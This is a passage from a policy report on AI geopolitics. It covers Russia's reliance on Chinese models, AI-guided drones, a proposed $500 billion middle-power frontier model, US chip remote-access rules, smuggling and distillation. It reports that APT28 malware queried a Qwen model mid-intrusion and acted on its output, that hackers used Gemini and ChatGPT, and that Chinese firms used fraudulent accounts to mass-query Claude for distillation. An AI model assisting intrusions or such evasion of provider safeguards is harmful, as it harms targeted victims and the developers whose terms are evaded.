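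The legal labels are a poor guide to what Russia could keep using if foreign suppliers cut it off. T-Bank has its own copy of Qwen, so Alibaba cannot stop it from using T-Pro. GigaChat is legally more Russian, but Sberbank needs foreign chips to train its successors. Russia's government plans to use AI by 2030 to offer at least 100 public services before citizens ask for them, and hospitals in 74 regions already use a state platform that helps doctors read medical images. Adapted models could do much of this work for years without an update.

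Russian businesses also use Chinese models directly. On Yandex's cloud platform, Yandex's own models processed 54 percent of tokens in the first half of 2026, Qwen 21.2 percent, DeepSeek 13.5 percent and an open-weight OpenAI model 7.5 percent, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). These figures understate China's share, because Yandex built some of its own models on Qwen. Customers like the low prices and can pay Chinese suppliers more easily than Western ones.

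Russia's Valdai Club, a discussion forum close to the Kremlin, proposes that Russian developers help Chinese AI products enter other former Soviet markets, according to the state news agency Sputnik. Distributing Chinese technology would leave Russian companies vulnerable if Beijing restricted foreign access to its newest models, as it was considering in August.

### Drones with American components

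Russia's military benefits greatly from simple AI. One example is Molniya, an attack drone that volunteers first designed in workshops. The operator chooses a target, and software on the drone follows that patch of the image, so the attack continues even if Ukrainian jamming cuts the radio link. The basic drone cost about $300 at first, compared with about $50,000 for the more sophisticated Lancet. In September 2025 Russia launched roughly 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets, according to CSIS. The software doesn't have to identify the target, so better frontier models would make little difference to it.

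A more advanced drone, the V2U, reportedly finds targets itself using YOLOv5, a freely available image-recognition network. Versions that Ukraine recovered in the summer of 2025 had mobile-network modems, but those recovered that autumn had no means of receiving orders. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. The missing modems are good evidence for this, although the evidence comes from one side in the war. CSIS also describes seven V2Us that left their planned route in May 2025 and attacked a gathering of vehicles and civilians. That incident is weaker evidence because the drones may still have had modems then, and an operator could have redirected them.

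To find out who makes the hardware, CSIS used a Ukrainian military intelligence database of more than 5,350 components from captured and crashed Russian weapons. It picked out 705 drone components that could support AI.

| Component | Number | Share from US companies | Other large suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% | Switzerland, over 20%; Netherlands, about 8% |
| Memory | 122 | 69% | – |
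| Sensors | 118 | 38% | China, about 16%; Japan, about 15% |

American companies made more than half of the components in the database, and Chinese companies made less than 9 percent. The database includes only components that Ukraine recovered and identified. The shares are based on where each manufacturer has its headquarters and don't show who sold the part to Russia. Since 2022, Western electronics have reached Russia mainly through China and Hong Kong, so Russia's drones depend on both American designs and Chinese traders.

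Most of the parts are ordinary commercial electronics. The V2U drone carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer also used in robots. Export controls can keep Russia from assembling 100,000 data-centre chips in one place much more easily than they can stop a trader from mailing a box of these small computers. For the same reason, an agreement that tracked only large data centres would have little effect on Russia's drones.

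### Hackers and propagandists

Russian intelligence services don't need a Russian frontier model because they use foreign ones. KCSI, a British centre for the study of intelligence, describes malware from APT28, a military intelligence unit, that queried a Qwen model during break-ins and acted on the output. Google and OpenAI have reported Russian groups using Gemini and ChatGPT to research targets and improve malicious software. Propagandists use AI to write in many languages and invent online personas.

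KCSI takes the use of Qwen as evidence that Russia has no equivalent model. That may be true, but hackers also have a good reason to use a popular foreign service, which hides their activity better than one run by Sberbank. American companies can close the accounts they detect, but they can't stop hackers from running a downloaded Chinese model.

World Finance's *Russia's other AI war* argues that a shortage of semiconductors matters far less for influence operations than for building advanced systems. The same is partly true of hacking, but the best open-weight models are still several months behind in cybersecurity. Defenders should therefore have better tools than Russian hackers who rely on those models, provided the defenders can get them. European agencies waited months for Mythos, which gave hackers time to catch up.

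### What Russia could disrupt

Russia has the means to undermine an AI agreement, but most of what it does now has another motive. Its hackers collect intelligence and support the war in Ukraine. Its smugglers are trying to obtain technology and have shown no particular wish to destroy export controls. Indian companies, including drug makers, exported servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips to Russia, according to 2024 reports cited by CSIS. If an AI agreement required governments to account for chips, the same networks could hide them.

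Russia also wants to export AI. One aim of the new law is to promote Russian AI abroad, and Sberbank is looking for customers in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that cannot afford to build their own systems. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, concedes that the bank's systems may be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones. According to Gateway House's *The Kremlin*, Sberbank can find contacts through an international AI alliance that Russia founded, whose 28 members include India.

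The Atlantic Council points out that the law doesn't say whether a foreign government would get its own copy of a model or only access to a service in Russia. A customer who got only the service would depend on Moscow instead of Washington or Beijing. Copies would cause more trouble for a safety agreement. If the United States and China agreed to stop publishing powerful weights, Russian companies could still adapt the ones they had and pass them to others. To supply newer models of the same quality, they would have to train them themselves, and they lack the chips to do that.

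At the United Nations, Russia has opposed restrictions on military AI but let resolutions on civilian AI pass. In December 2023, Russia was one of four countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 152 supported. A year later, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against another resolution on these weapons, which arranged further talks. But in March 2024, Russia allowed an American-sponsored resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which covers only non-military uses, to pass without a vote.

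This record suggests Moscow mainly wants to protect its weapons programmes. Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, so Russia's votes have had little practical effect. It has more power in the Geneva talks on conventional weapons, where decisions require consensus, and in the Security Council, where it has a veto. The United States and China could make an AI agreement without using either forum. China might not support Russia in those forums anyway, since it has repeatedly called for limits on fully autonomous weapons, while Russian officials want as few limits as possible.

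Nuclear threats would be a last resort, and Russia is not known to have made one over AI. A threat to start a nuclear war over a limit on training runs would be hard to believe, but it would be more credible if Russian leaders thought an American system was about to make their nuclear forces useless, for example by finding their submarines or disabling their command networks. Russia's published doctrine already allows a nuclear response to an attack on facilities whose loss would prevent its forces from retaliating. A nuclear threat to stop such a system would resemble the sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes as a deterrent.

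Russia is also adding AI to its nuclear forces, which Sokolov says is among the aims of its armaments programme for 2027 to 2036. The programme is secret, and the public statements do not show whether AI would have any part in a decision to launch. If it did, the United States and China would have a safety problem that an agreement between the two of them could not solve.

### What a US-China agreement would mean for Moscow

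Whether Russia would have a motive to wreck an agreement depends on the agreement's terms. A limit on training larger models would help Russia, because the US and China would stop pulling further ahead and Russian developers could catch up by adapting published models. The limit would also reduce the risk that either superpower gained a decisive military advantage. Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. If he believes this, he should prefer that no country get far ahead.

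Limits on open-weight models would hurt Russia more than most countries, since its AI industry is built on Qwen and DeepSeek. Chip tracking would threaten its grey-market supply, and data centre inspections might expose military work. Russia might also fear that China would need it less after settling its AI dispute with the United States. Russia would probably be a spoiler with limited demands, in Stedman's terms. It might accept an agreement that exempted existing open models and Russian weapons, but try to evade a stricter one.

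China could make the agreement difficult to evade. Russia relies on Chinese models and on Chinese traders for much of its electronics, and Beijing could restrict both if it cared enough. SMIC and Hua Hong have already put their own interests ahead of Russia's. Beijing would have less control over hackers using models they have already downloaded.

Membership of WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation that Russia helped to found, adds little to this pressure. No known provision of its founding agreement would stop Russia from exporting an adapted model or using one in a cyberattack, though WAICO may later adopt standards that Russia finds inconvenient.

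### Is Russia too weak to matter?

The economist Kiselev (2026) blames Russia's absence from the AI race on its institutions, arguing that concentrated political power leads to technological stagnation. His main evidence is that talented Russians succeed elsewhere. *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that Nebius, a company in the Netherlands set up by Yandex's founder, has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with computing power. Kiselev thinks no company based in Russia could have won that contract, because foreign customers would fear giving the Russian state access to their data. If he is right, even lifting sanctions would not produce a Russian frontier developer.

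Gateway House is more impressed that Russia has a working AI industry at all after more than 26,000 sanctions, but it agrees that the country is not a contender at the level of the United States or China. KCSI shares Kiselev's low opinion of Russian technology but disagrees about how much this weakness matters, arguing that an intelligence service needs to use AI effectively more than it needs to lead in developing it. For example, the Russian hackers whose malware queried Qwen benefited from a model they had no part in training.

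Kiselev therefore shows that Russia will not win the race, but it might still be able to disrupt an agreement between the leaders. Its weakness rules out some kinds of disruption. For example, a developer trying to escape limits on frontier training could not move to Russia, because the country lacks the chips and has trouble connecting new data centres to the grid. But stealing the weights of an unreleased model or covertly attacking an American laboratory during a crisis would require skilled hackers and comparatively little computing power.

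## The proposal that middle powers build a frontier model together

India, the European Union and Russia are each funding their own models, but none is near the frontier. In June 2026, days after the US order against the Claude models, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, worked out what it would take for allied democracies to build a frontier model together. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. Leicht invites readers to treat the essay either as a plan or as proof that the idea is hopeless, and he expects governments to reject it. But he argues that nothing cheaper would make these democracies secure if the best AI systems prove decisive and the US proves unreliable.

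### What the money would buy

Leicht's estimates add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to keep voters' support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
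| Electricity, power plants and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht assumes the project would need about as much computing power as one leading American developer has already scheduled. That means 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts. The project would have few customers at first, but it would need chips for experiments, for training and for running the AI agents that write its code.

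He would spread the data centres among countries with available electricity, such as Australia, Spain and the Nordic countries, which have renewables, and France, which has nuclear power. Speed would matter more than cheap electricity. The Carnegie Endowment's June 2026 study of data centre costs estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime. At that rate, delaying the whole project by a year would cost at least $25 billion to $30 billion. Until the data centres were ready, the project would take over public supercomputers and rent whatever chips it could find. Anthropic already pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster.

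The staff would include about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical employees, most of them hired from American developers. Leicht describes such hiring as a mostly legal form of industrial espionage, because researchers bring their former employers' methods with them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives some reason to think that know-how spreads. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Leicht warns that hiring will become less useful as companies grow more secretive and AI agents do more of the research.

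The $80 billion for voters would fund cheaper electricity for industry, payments to regions that host data centres, and compensation for people the project harms. Leicht thinks the project could have a frontier model within two years of launch if all goes well.

### Who would pay and who would decide

Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees and might prefer to bargain with Washington separately. He does not divide the bill among the members. The table shows their shares if it were split by economic output, using approximate figures for 2025.

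| Member | Annual output | Share with three members | Share with six members |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $21 trillion | $418 billion | $297 billion |
| Japan | $4.3 trillion | – | $61 billion |
| United Kingdom | $4.0 trillion | – | $57 billion |
| Canada | $2.3 trillion | $46 billion | $33 billion |
| South Korea | $1.9 trillion | – | $27 billion |
| Australia | $1.8 trillion | $36 billion | $25 billion |

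Three members would pay about 0.5 percent of their combined output each year, and six would pay about 0.35 percent. Rich countries can afford this, and Leicht points out that Germany has taken on special debt packages of a similar size. But if there were three members, the EU's share would be more than 35 times the public money on offer for its seven gigafactories. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI, Leicht said that probably no treasury would happily pay its share today.

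In return, the governments would own the developer. Leicht compares this to Airbus, the European aircraft maker, in which the public carried the early risk. If the project succeeded, the governments could later sell some of their shares. The founders would make the technical decisions, as they do at an American developer. The governments would not run the developer themselves, but each would appoint a "czar" of ministerial rank to represent it. Countries outside the coalition could buy guaranteed access without full voting rights.

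Leicht doesn't specify the voting rules, and members would find it hard to agree on them. If votes were proportional to funding, the EU could overrule Canada and Australia on everything. If all three had one vote each, Canada and Australia could overrule the EU while paying a sixth of the cost between them.

### Is $500 billion the right figure?

The project would cost $125 billion a year, a little over half of Amazon's $220 billion capital budget for 2026. Leicht calls comparisons with cloud companies misleading, because those companies need chips to serve billions of people and the project would not. His estimate comes to about $50 billion per gigawatt, compared with $30 billion for the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE. He says he allowed extra for inexperienced builders and a crowded market for chips, so his estimate for data centres seems cautious.

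Leicht budgets $10 billion for the 150 senior researchers, but at the salaries he gives, $5 million to $8 million a year, they would cost less than $5 billion over four years. A larger problem is that the budget ends after those four years, when the developer would still have to buy new chips to keep up. Leicht expects governments to keep subsidising it for the foreseeable future. He also expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, according to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), a summary of the interview. By that estimate, the price had already reached $600 billion by December.

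*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), an Oxford study, is more optimistic, concluding that the computing power middle powers have, plan or could soon obtain would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years. However, the EU's gigafactories will have the equivalent of only 600,000 H100 chips even after expansion, while the 3 million newer chips in Leicht's estimate would equal 6 million to 9 million H100s. The two estimates could both be right if a coalition's planned computing power is enough to train one competitive model but not to keep up afterwards. The Oxford study says that keeping up would probably take much more investment.

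### Importing AI and using it well

Leicht had previously advised middle powers against building frontier models. In his essay *Import Imperatives*, he recommended that they buy AI from several foreign developers under national agreements. This would protect them from price rises if they could switch suppliers easily, and from rationing if their suppliers had data centres in several countries. To prepare for a complete cut-off, governments would keep secure data centres for defence, and European allies might share a weaker developer such as Mistral as a fallback.

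He had thought a complete cut-off was unlikely because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility. After the June order, he concluded that officials had not seriously considered the effect on allies, and a government that isn't thinking about its credibility won't be restrained by the fear of losing it. He still prefers importing, but now sees a joint model as the only real protection if importing fails.

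A country that imports models must still put them to use. In *The Race Worth Winning*, also published by the Foundation for American Innovation, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can still win the race to do this. These countries cannot control whether others build advanced AI, but they have working bureaucracies and industries that AI could transform. The paper leaves open how to reform public services, which part of the AI economy a country should try to occupy, and how to support citizens as income shifts from workers to owners of capital and to the countries that build AI. It also leaves open how to guarantee access to the models, which is the hardest problem for the strategy because a country that has reorganised its hospitals and factories around a foreign model suffers most if it loses access to that model.

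*Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, by the Belgian writer Jo Caudron, argues that Europe needs the most useful models and can do without the most powerful. Caudron dismisses the fear of domination because he thinks no superpower could use AI as a weapon without bringing down the world order. That may be true of an all-out attack, but Washington withheld Mythos from its allies and did itself little harm.

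In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) makes a stronger case against depending on American models. She argues that a manufacturer that connects one to all its internal systems reveals its methods, prices and contracts to the supplier. Once the manufacturer also relies on the supplier's cloud, it cannot switch to another, so the supplier can take a growing share of the profits. Caffarra compares this to Europe's experience with app stores and search engines, whose owners promised fair access to businesses that depended on them. She points to open-weight models as an alternative.

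Whether manufacturers would be trapped depends on how hard it is to replace a model. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* finds little lock-in among models but a great deal in chip supply. A manufacturer can therefore avoid much of the danger by keeping its data on its own servers and designing its software to work with several models, but probably not if it buys the model, cloud and software as a package.

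### Trading a chokepoint for access

A country can also make sure that whoever cuts it off would lose something by doing so. Leicht would prefer to let an American developer build a large data centre there quickly, ideally a gigawatt within one or two years. In return, the developer would promise to sell its models in that country whenever it sold them in the United States. He would have countries sign these deals with companies rather than with the US government, because Washington tends to bring unrelated disputes into negotiations. In December 2025, for example, it brought up food safety standards during technology talks with Britain. A developer with valuable data centres abroad would also have a reason to lobby Washington on behalf of the countries hosting them.

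This arrangement would not have helped in June, when Americans also lost access to Fable 5. It also would not secure access to a model like Mythos, which the American public cannot buy. Leicht says that to get such models, allies would also have to meet US security standards, including limits on their ties to China.

Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* suggests that countries also buy shares in frontier developers and use so much AI that cutting them off would hurt the developers' revenue. Allies could also offer to keep supplying chips in exchange for access. But a United States with superintelligence might no longer need their chips, so the paper proposes that allies demand "kill switches" on American data centres that would let them destroy the centres if Washington broke the deal. Washington seems very unlikely to agree to this while it can still refuse.

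In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj replies to Leicht by proposing that middle powers pool their chokepoints before they try to build a model. They could combine Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. A group would be harder to punish than the Netherlands alone, though Washington could still try to win over its members one at a time. Leicht's project has the same weakness, so guywj recommends testing whether the coalition holds together before anyone spends $500 billion. If the test took a year and failed, the delay would add about $200 billion to the project's cost, by Leicht's estimate.

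### Could the project survive American opposition?

The project is meant to end its members' dependence on American AI, but it would need millions of American chips. Leicht admits that the US government, having kept Fable from foreigners, is unlikely to help them build their own model. Washington hesitates to cut off China's chip supply partly because this would push Chinese companies to make better chips. Europe has no equivalent of Huawei, so this concern would not stop Washington from cutting off Europe.

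Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked the chips, the members would restrict the lithography machines and materials that American AI also depends on. Nvidia would suffer from such a dispute, so it would have a strong reason to lobby for continued sales. The shield would be weakest at the start, because a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia would have ASML but not South Korea's memory chips. The members would also be using their best bargaining asset to protect the project, so they could no longer trade it for access to American models.

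Even with Washington's permission, the project might not be able to get the chips. Silicon Continent reports a projection that AI chips will take 90 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2027, up from 9 percent in 2025. Nvidia and the big cloud companies already have contracts for several years of supply. The project would also need American coding agents until it had its own, and Anthropic restricts the use of its best models for developing competing ones.

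Washington could also retaliate outside AI, with tariffs or by withholding intelligence that Europe needs to help Ukraine. Leicht concedes that AI policy offers no defence against this.

The members might not stay together. Each would prefer that the others took the risk, and the United States could offer a wavering country data centres and exemptions from export controls. Leicht proposes that members irrevocably commit most of their money and infrastructure at the start, and that latecomers be charged more. This would discourage countries from leaving or waiting to join, but it would also make joining harder, because a parliament would have to bind its successors to an unproven project.

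Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, considers AI independence unattainable and recommends small partnerships in which countries combine different strengths. Building a frontier model together would not make the members fully independent, since their next generation of chips would still come from Nvidia. But they would own the model and could keep running it on the chips they had, even after an embargo.

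A cheaper project could aim to stay a few months behind the frontier, but Leicht rejects this compromise. He argues that if the United States shared its best models, countries could import them, and if it kept them secret, a follower would have nothing to copy. This argument does not account for short interruptions like the one in June, when a slightly weaker European model would have been a good substitute for most users. Leicht himself had suggested keeping Mistral as a fallback for this reason.

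### Would a third contender worsen the race?

If the project succeeded, American and Chinese developers would have another close competitor, and so less time to test their models before release. The project would also be under time pressure, since it would have to show results before voters lost patience. A limit on training agreed only by the US and China would no longer cover every frontier developer.

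The project would have little effect at first. Chip production is limited, so many of the project's chips would otherwise have gone to American companies, and the project might even slow those companies slightly. The project may also never catch up. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. In that case, a late entrant would add to the tension without gaining much influence over the outcome.

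AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which having more contenders helps. Dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier, but governments delay superintelligence until 2040, developers make all AI research public, and countries can destroy one another's computing power if the arrangement breaks down. The scenario is a recommendation and doesn't show that this would work. It does suggest that a third contender is much less dangerous if an agreement already limits the pace of AI development, but Leicht's project would probably start without such an agreement.

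*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States lead a joint project with its allies. This would avoid creating a third competitor, but the allies would still depend on the government that excluded them in June. An open-weight follower would spread dangerous abilities more widely than either joint project would, if those projects kept their weights private. Leicht warns that if such a follower stayed four months behind, American defenders would have only four months with each new ability before terrorists and hostile states could use it too.

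### Carnegie's four scenarios

The best strategy depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil of Carnegie describe four scenarios based on the speed of progress and the size of the frontier premium.

In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large. Developers have learned to prevent distillation and protect their methods, American chips stay ahead of Chinese ones, and US security agencies restrict the best models. Some countries' best chance is then to hold a position in the supply chain that makes the US government reluctant to cut them off. The strategies for the other scenarios also follow from the speed of progress and the size of the premium.

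| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Strategy likely to do best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Trade a chokepoint for access |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganise companies and public services quickly around cheap models |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate a place among trusted users |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Adopt cheap models where they help most |

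The Carnegie paper judges that chokepoints are valuable in almost every future. A joint frontier model is worth $500 billion only if it is much better than the models countries could download instead. It would be easiest to build if progress were slow, because the frontier would not move far during construction. The project is therefore both most needed and most likely to fail in Chokepoint World, where frontier models have a large advantage and progress is fast.

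For most uses, the evidence from late 2026 fits Transform or Die, because progress is fast and cheap models are keeping up. In June Leicht put the lag of open models at about four months and expected it to grow, but Raschka's December figure of about three months shows no such growth so far.

Cybersecurity is closer to Chokepoint World, because open models lag further behind in this field and Anthropic restricts its strongest hacking model. The lag has shrunk since 2025, but it could grow again if American developers withheld more of their best models or if Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing theirs. A coalition that waited for clear evidence that the lag was growing before starting Leicht's project would need about two more years to reach the frontier, even if everything went well.

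## How chips and models spread through third countries

On 19 November 2026 a US rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Until then, a Chinese developer that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in a country such as Malaysia. AI capabilities also spread through smuggled chips, distillation and published weights. Countries outside the race take part as hosts, middlemen and publishers. Governments can police some of these routes much better than others.

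### How Chinese companies used chips abroad

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Since January 2026 it has considered licences for older chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). But the Commerce Department's long-standing advice that remote use is not an export also covered computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore import Nvidia chips and rent them to a developer in Beijing without the chips entering China. The developer would send its code and data over the internet and download the finished model.

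Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that uses data centres across Southeast Asia, rents computing power to Chinese firms, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

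Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips through their foreign subsidiaries. The US has required a licence for such sales since November 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But when the Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it seemed to open a gap in these controls. Chinese companies with operations in countries like Malaysia may have used it to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence, according to Quartz (2026).

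Commerce issued guidance closing the gap on 31 May 2026. It is unclear how many chips had gone through by then, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using such chips until further notice, but did not define the term (Holland & Knight, 2026).

### What the November rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls chips rather than the rental of their computing power. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. If a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips, its owner or operator must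 get the licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 760 H100s could repeat the pretraining of India's Sarvam 105B in about a month, but would need more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

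Training a Chinese developer's frontier model at one site would therefore require a licence. The developer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies and use them for experiments or to serve customers, but slow connections between the sites would make a single large training run very difficult. Under the rule, data centres that share work over a network count as one.

Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must all investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. Failing to ask does not protect them, because "knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. But a Chinese company could rent through a firm registered elsewhere, and a small cloud provider may struggle to trace that firm's owners. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. A company like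 ByteDance could keep renting chips to recommend videos to its users, but the data centre would have to make sure the company was not using them to train a chatbot.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. Shipments to American companies there are exempt in return for monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Amazon can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian cloud company can, which will make Malaysia more dependent on American providers.

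The rule affects other excluded powers too. India plans to sell time on its idle AI chips to customers anywhere in the world, and its cloud companies will now have to check whether those customers are Chinese. Kazakhstan's president has invited Sberbank and Yandex to use data centres there, but a Kazakh company would need an American licence to rent either of them capacity above the threshold. Commerce says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower export status.

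Congress has been considering a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access itself. Representative Michael Lawler introduced it in 2025 and the House passed it 369 to 22, but it still needs the Senate's approval. Commerce could make its rule without the act because foreign data centres have to import their American chips. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, where Chinese customers can use chips that were never exported.

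The rule may be difficult to enforce. Morrison Foerster considers some of Commerce's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable. The Bureau of Industry and Security has to enforce the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

### What Moonshot and Z.ai expect to lose

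Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its next big model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. The new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to Faisal's summary of a Reuters report.

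These forecasts come from unnamed people who know the companies, and the one for Moonshot is a worst case. Commerce will consider licences case by case, and Moonshot can still rent chips inside China. GLM-5.5 was probably late already, since the rule took effect only in the second half of the month when Z.ai had planned to release it. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also attributes the slower rollouts to new safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic that make their models harder to copy.

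A slowdown at Moonshot would affect other countries too. Suppose each new Kimi model came out three months behind the best closed models, as the current one roughly is, and nobody else published a better open model before the next Kimi release. With six months between releases, the lag would grow to nine months before the next model arrived. With twelve months, it would grow to fifteen. Indian companies and Russian banks that build on Chinese weights would have to wait for the next release. Washington's rule against China would therefore also weaken the models that American allies could fall back on if Washington cut them off again.

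### Does the rule restore the checks in the UAE?

When Commerce exempted the Emirati company G42 from chip licences in July, it also removed the limits on Chinese remote access that those licences contained, as Just Security pointed out. The November rule restores part of this protection by adding a control to part 744 of the export regulations, where licence requirements depend on who will use a product and for what. The control applies to data centres "wherever located". It still covers G42 because, under the July rule in the Federal Register, a place on the list of approved buyers "does not overcome" the requirements in part 744. G42 would therefore need a licence to rent 10,000 of its Nvidia chips to Alibaba. Nvidia would also need one if it knew of the plan when it shipped the chips.

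The rule doesn't cover smaller rentals. The threshold is roughly 1 percent of the computing power of the 35,000 chips that Commerce licensed for G42 in 2025, so G42 could rent that much to Chinese customers without a licence. The rule also doesn't restore the physical security and cybersecurity conditions in the old licences.

The US government also gets less information than it did. The licences required reporting, whereas under the November rule G42 must check its own customers and apply for a licence if it finds that it needs one. Commerce has an export control officer in the UAE, but G42's system for tracking who uses its chips is voluntary and still a pilot. Large Chinese rentals in the UAE are again illegal without a licence, but American officials are less likely to notice such a rental than they were before July.

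Commerce has a stronger threat than it had in July. It could lower the UAE's export status if the government tolerated evasion, or refuse to keep G42 on the list after April 2027. If G42 helped one Chinese customer evade the controls, it would risk its whole supply of American chips, and that risk probably deters it more than the checks do.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling gives a Chinese company the chips themselves. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade. If all 140,000 chips were H100s, they would have about a fifth of the computing power at Amazon's site in Indiana.

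Typically a company in a third country orders servers, tells the supplier that it will use them itself, then ships them elsewhere. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with deceiving suppliers about who would receive servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers, worth $390 million, had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and their final destination was unclear.

US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. If they are right, the company was both renting chips to Chinese customers, which was legal, and helping to smuggle them. Officials who visit a data centre would need to count its chips as well as ask who uses them.

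The evidence about the Gulf is thinner. In January 2025 an unnamed source told Reuters that organised smuggling to China had run through the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore, but gave no quantities. The UAE is not among the five countries that the November rule singles out as diversion risks. Its wartime support for the United States may partly explain the omission, although its buyers already needed either a licence or a place on Commerce's list.

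Closing the rental market could increase smuggling, because Chinese developers that can no longer rent Blackwell chips would pay more for smuggled ones. They would still struggle to replace a large rented cluster with smuggled chips, which arrive in small batches, come without the manufacturer's support, and need a data centre in China with the right power and cooling.

### Copying a model through its answers

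Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, works with fairly little data. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its own R1 model, which made them much better at mathematics and programming. Companies commonly distill their own models, but American companies object when others distill theirs, which their terms of service forbid.

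In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies reached it through services that resell access. An account that appears to belong to a customer in Singapore or Dubai attracts less suspicion.

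Anthropic has a commercial interest in attributing its competitors' progress to copying, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the competitors' models improved. Distillation also cannot replace pretraining. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would produce 32 billion tokens, less than 0.3 percent of the text Sarvam used to train its larger model. But a leading model's answers are much more useful than ordinary web text for teaching a model to reason or write code, so the copying probably saved these companies much expensive experimentation.

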